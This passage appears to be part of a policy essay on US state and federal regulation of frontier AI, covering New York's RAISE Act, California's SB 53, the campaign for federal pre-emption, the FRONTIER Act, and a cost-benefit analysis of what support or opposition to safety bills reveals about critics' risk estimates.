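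New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that its drafters had copied much of SB 53, including the definition of catastrophic risk. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI at the expense* had objected to an earlier version because of the powers it gave the attorney general. Ball, however, said in The Cognitive Revolution's June 2026 podcast *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that these two laws and a similar one in Illinois, which adds audits, were among the best-drafted state AI laws. He added that they deal with cyber and biological dangers that are "clearly not fake anymore". He was about to join a company those laws regulate, but he had favoured SB 53 well before then.

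### The campaign for federal pre-emption

Supporters of pre-emption want Congress to override state AI laws so that companies face one set of rules. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explained an early attempt, a clause in a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI. The Senate rejected the clause 99 to 1, and an attempt to add pre-emption to a defence bill also failed, as The New Republic reported.

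Thierer testified to a House subcommittee in September 2025, shortly before Newsom signed SB 53 (Thierer 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). He put state rules on the most advanced models first among those Congress should override. He argued that such rules reach far beyond the state that makes them, and that state officials lack the expertise and classified intelligence to judge AI safety. In support, he cited two essays from Andreessen's firm, one on the paperwork burden on small companies and the other on the constitutional limits of state regulation.

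He proposed that a federal standards body oversee the safety of advanced models, with more money and authority if Congress wished, and he was open to "light-touch" federal rules on transparency or liability. Overseeing the models themselves is in tension with his advice a year earlier to regulate only what AI does in the world. But these proposals don't bring superintelligence under his exception, because light rules are not strong precautions. A search for his views on the RAISE Act found nothing.

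The argument that state laws conflict is weaker for catastrophe than for most other subjects. The Carnegie Endowment observed that because New York followed California, developers had not faced the heavy extra burden that supporters of pre-emption predicted. Ball also favours a federal law, but he thinks many of its supporters focus on the wrong state laws. In his view, the real confusion comes from hundreds of state laws on faked images, pricing algorithms and chatbots that offer therapy.

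In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that combined federal safety rules with a three-year override of state laws on AI development, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought it the best federal framework yet for the safety of advanced AI, but judged that the override would make the whole bill do more harm than good. In July the two introduced the safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post, gives the date as 23 July). It would require independent audits of large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. An audit requirement is a rule about mechanisms, though Thierer had quoted Obernolte in 2024 as an ally against rules that focus on "mechanisms instead of on outcomes".

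### How much a position on a bill reveals

A critic's view of a law depends on its cost as well as on how large the critic thinks the danger is. Suppose a transparency law costs $100 million and removes one-thousandth of the extinction risk. Using Posner's figure of $600 trillion for the cost of extinction, the law is worth $600 million to someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and $60 billion to someone who puts it at 10%. Both should support it, so we can't tell from their support which of them thinks the risk is higher. If the law cost $10 billion, only the second should support it.

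Opposition to a cheap law is stronger evidence of how a critic rates the risk, but it is still ambiguous. On these figures, a critic who rejects the $100 million law must put the risk below one in 6,000, think the law would not work, or expect costs that the $100 million leaves out, such as a regulator that keeps expanding. Someone who places AI extinction risk firmly inside the exception could oppose the law for either of the last two reasons, and might oppose it more strongly if he thought it would give people a false sense of safety.

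In a debate with the physicist Max Tegmark about banning superintelligence, Ball said he suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government, according to Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*. A better question for an opponent who relies on that restraint is what he would want if a company proved him wrong, or if the model did its damage before release. By June 2026 Ball expected the most consequential decisions to come before any release, when rules about released products do not apply.
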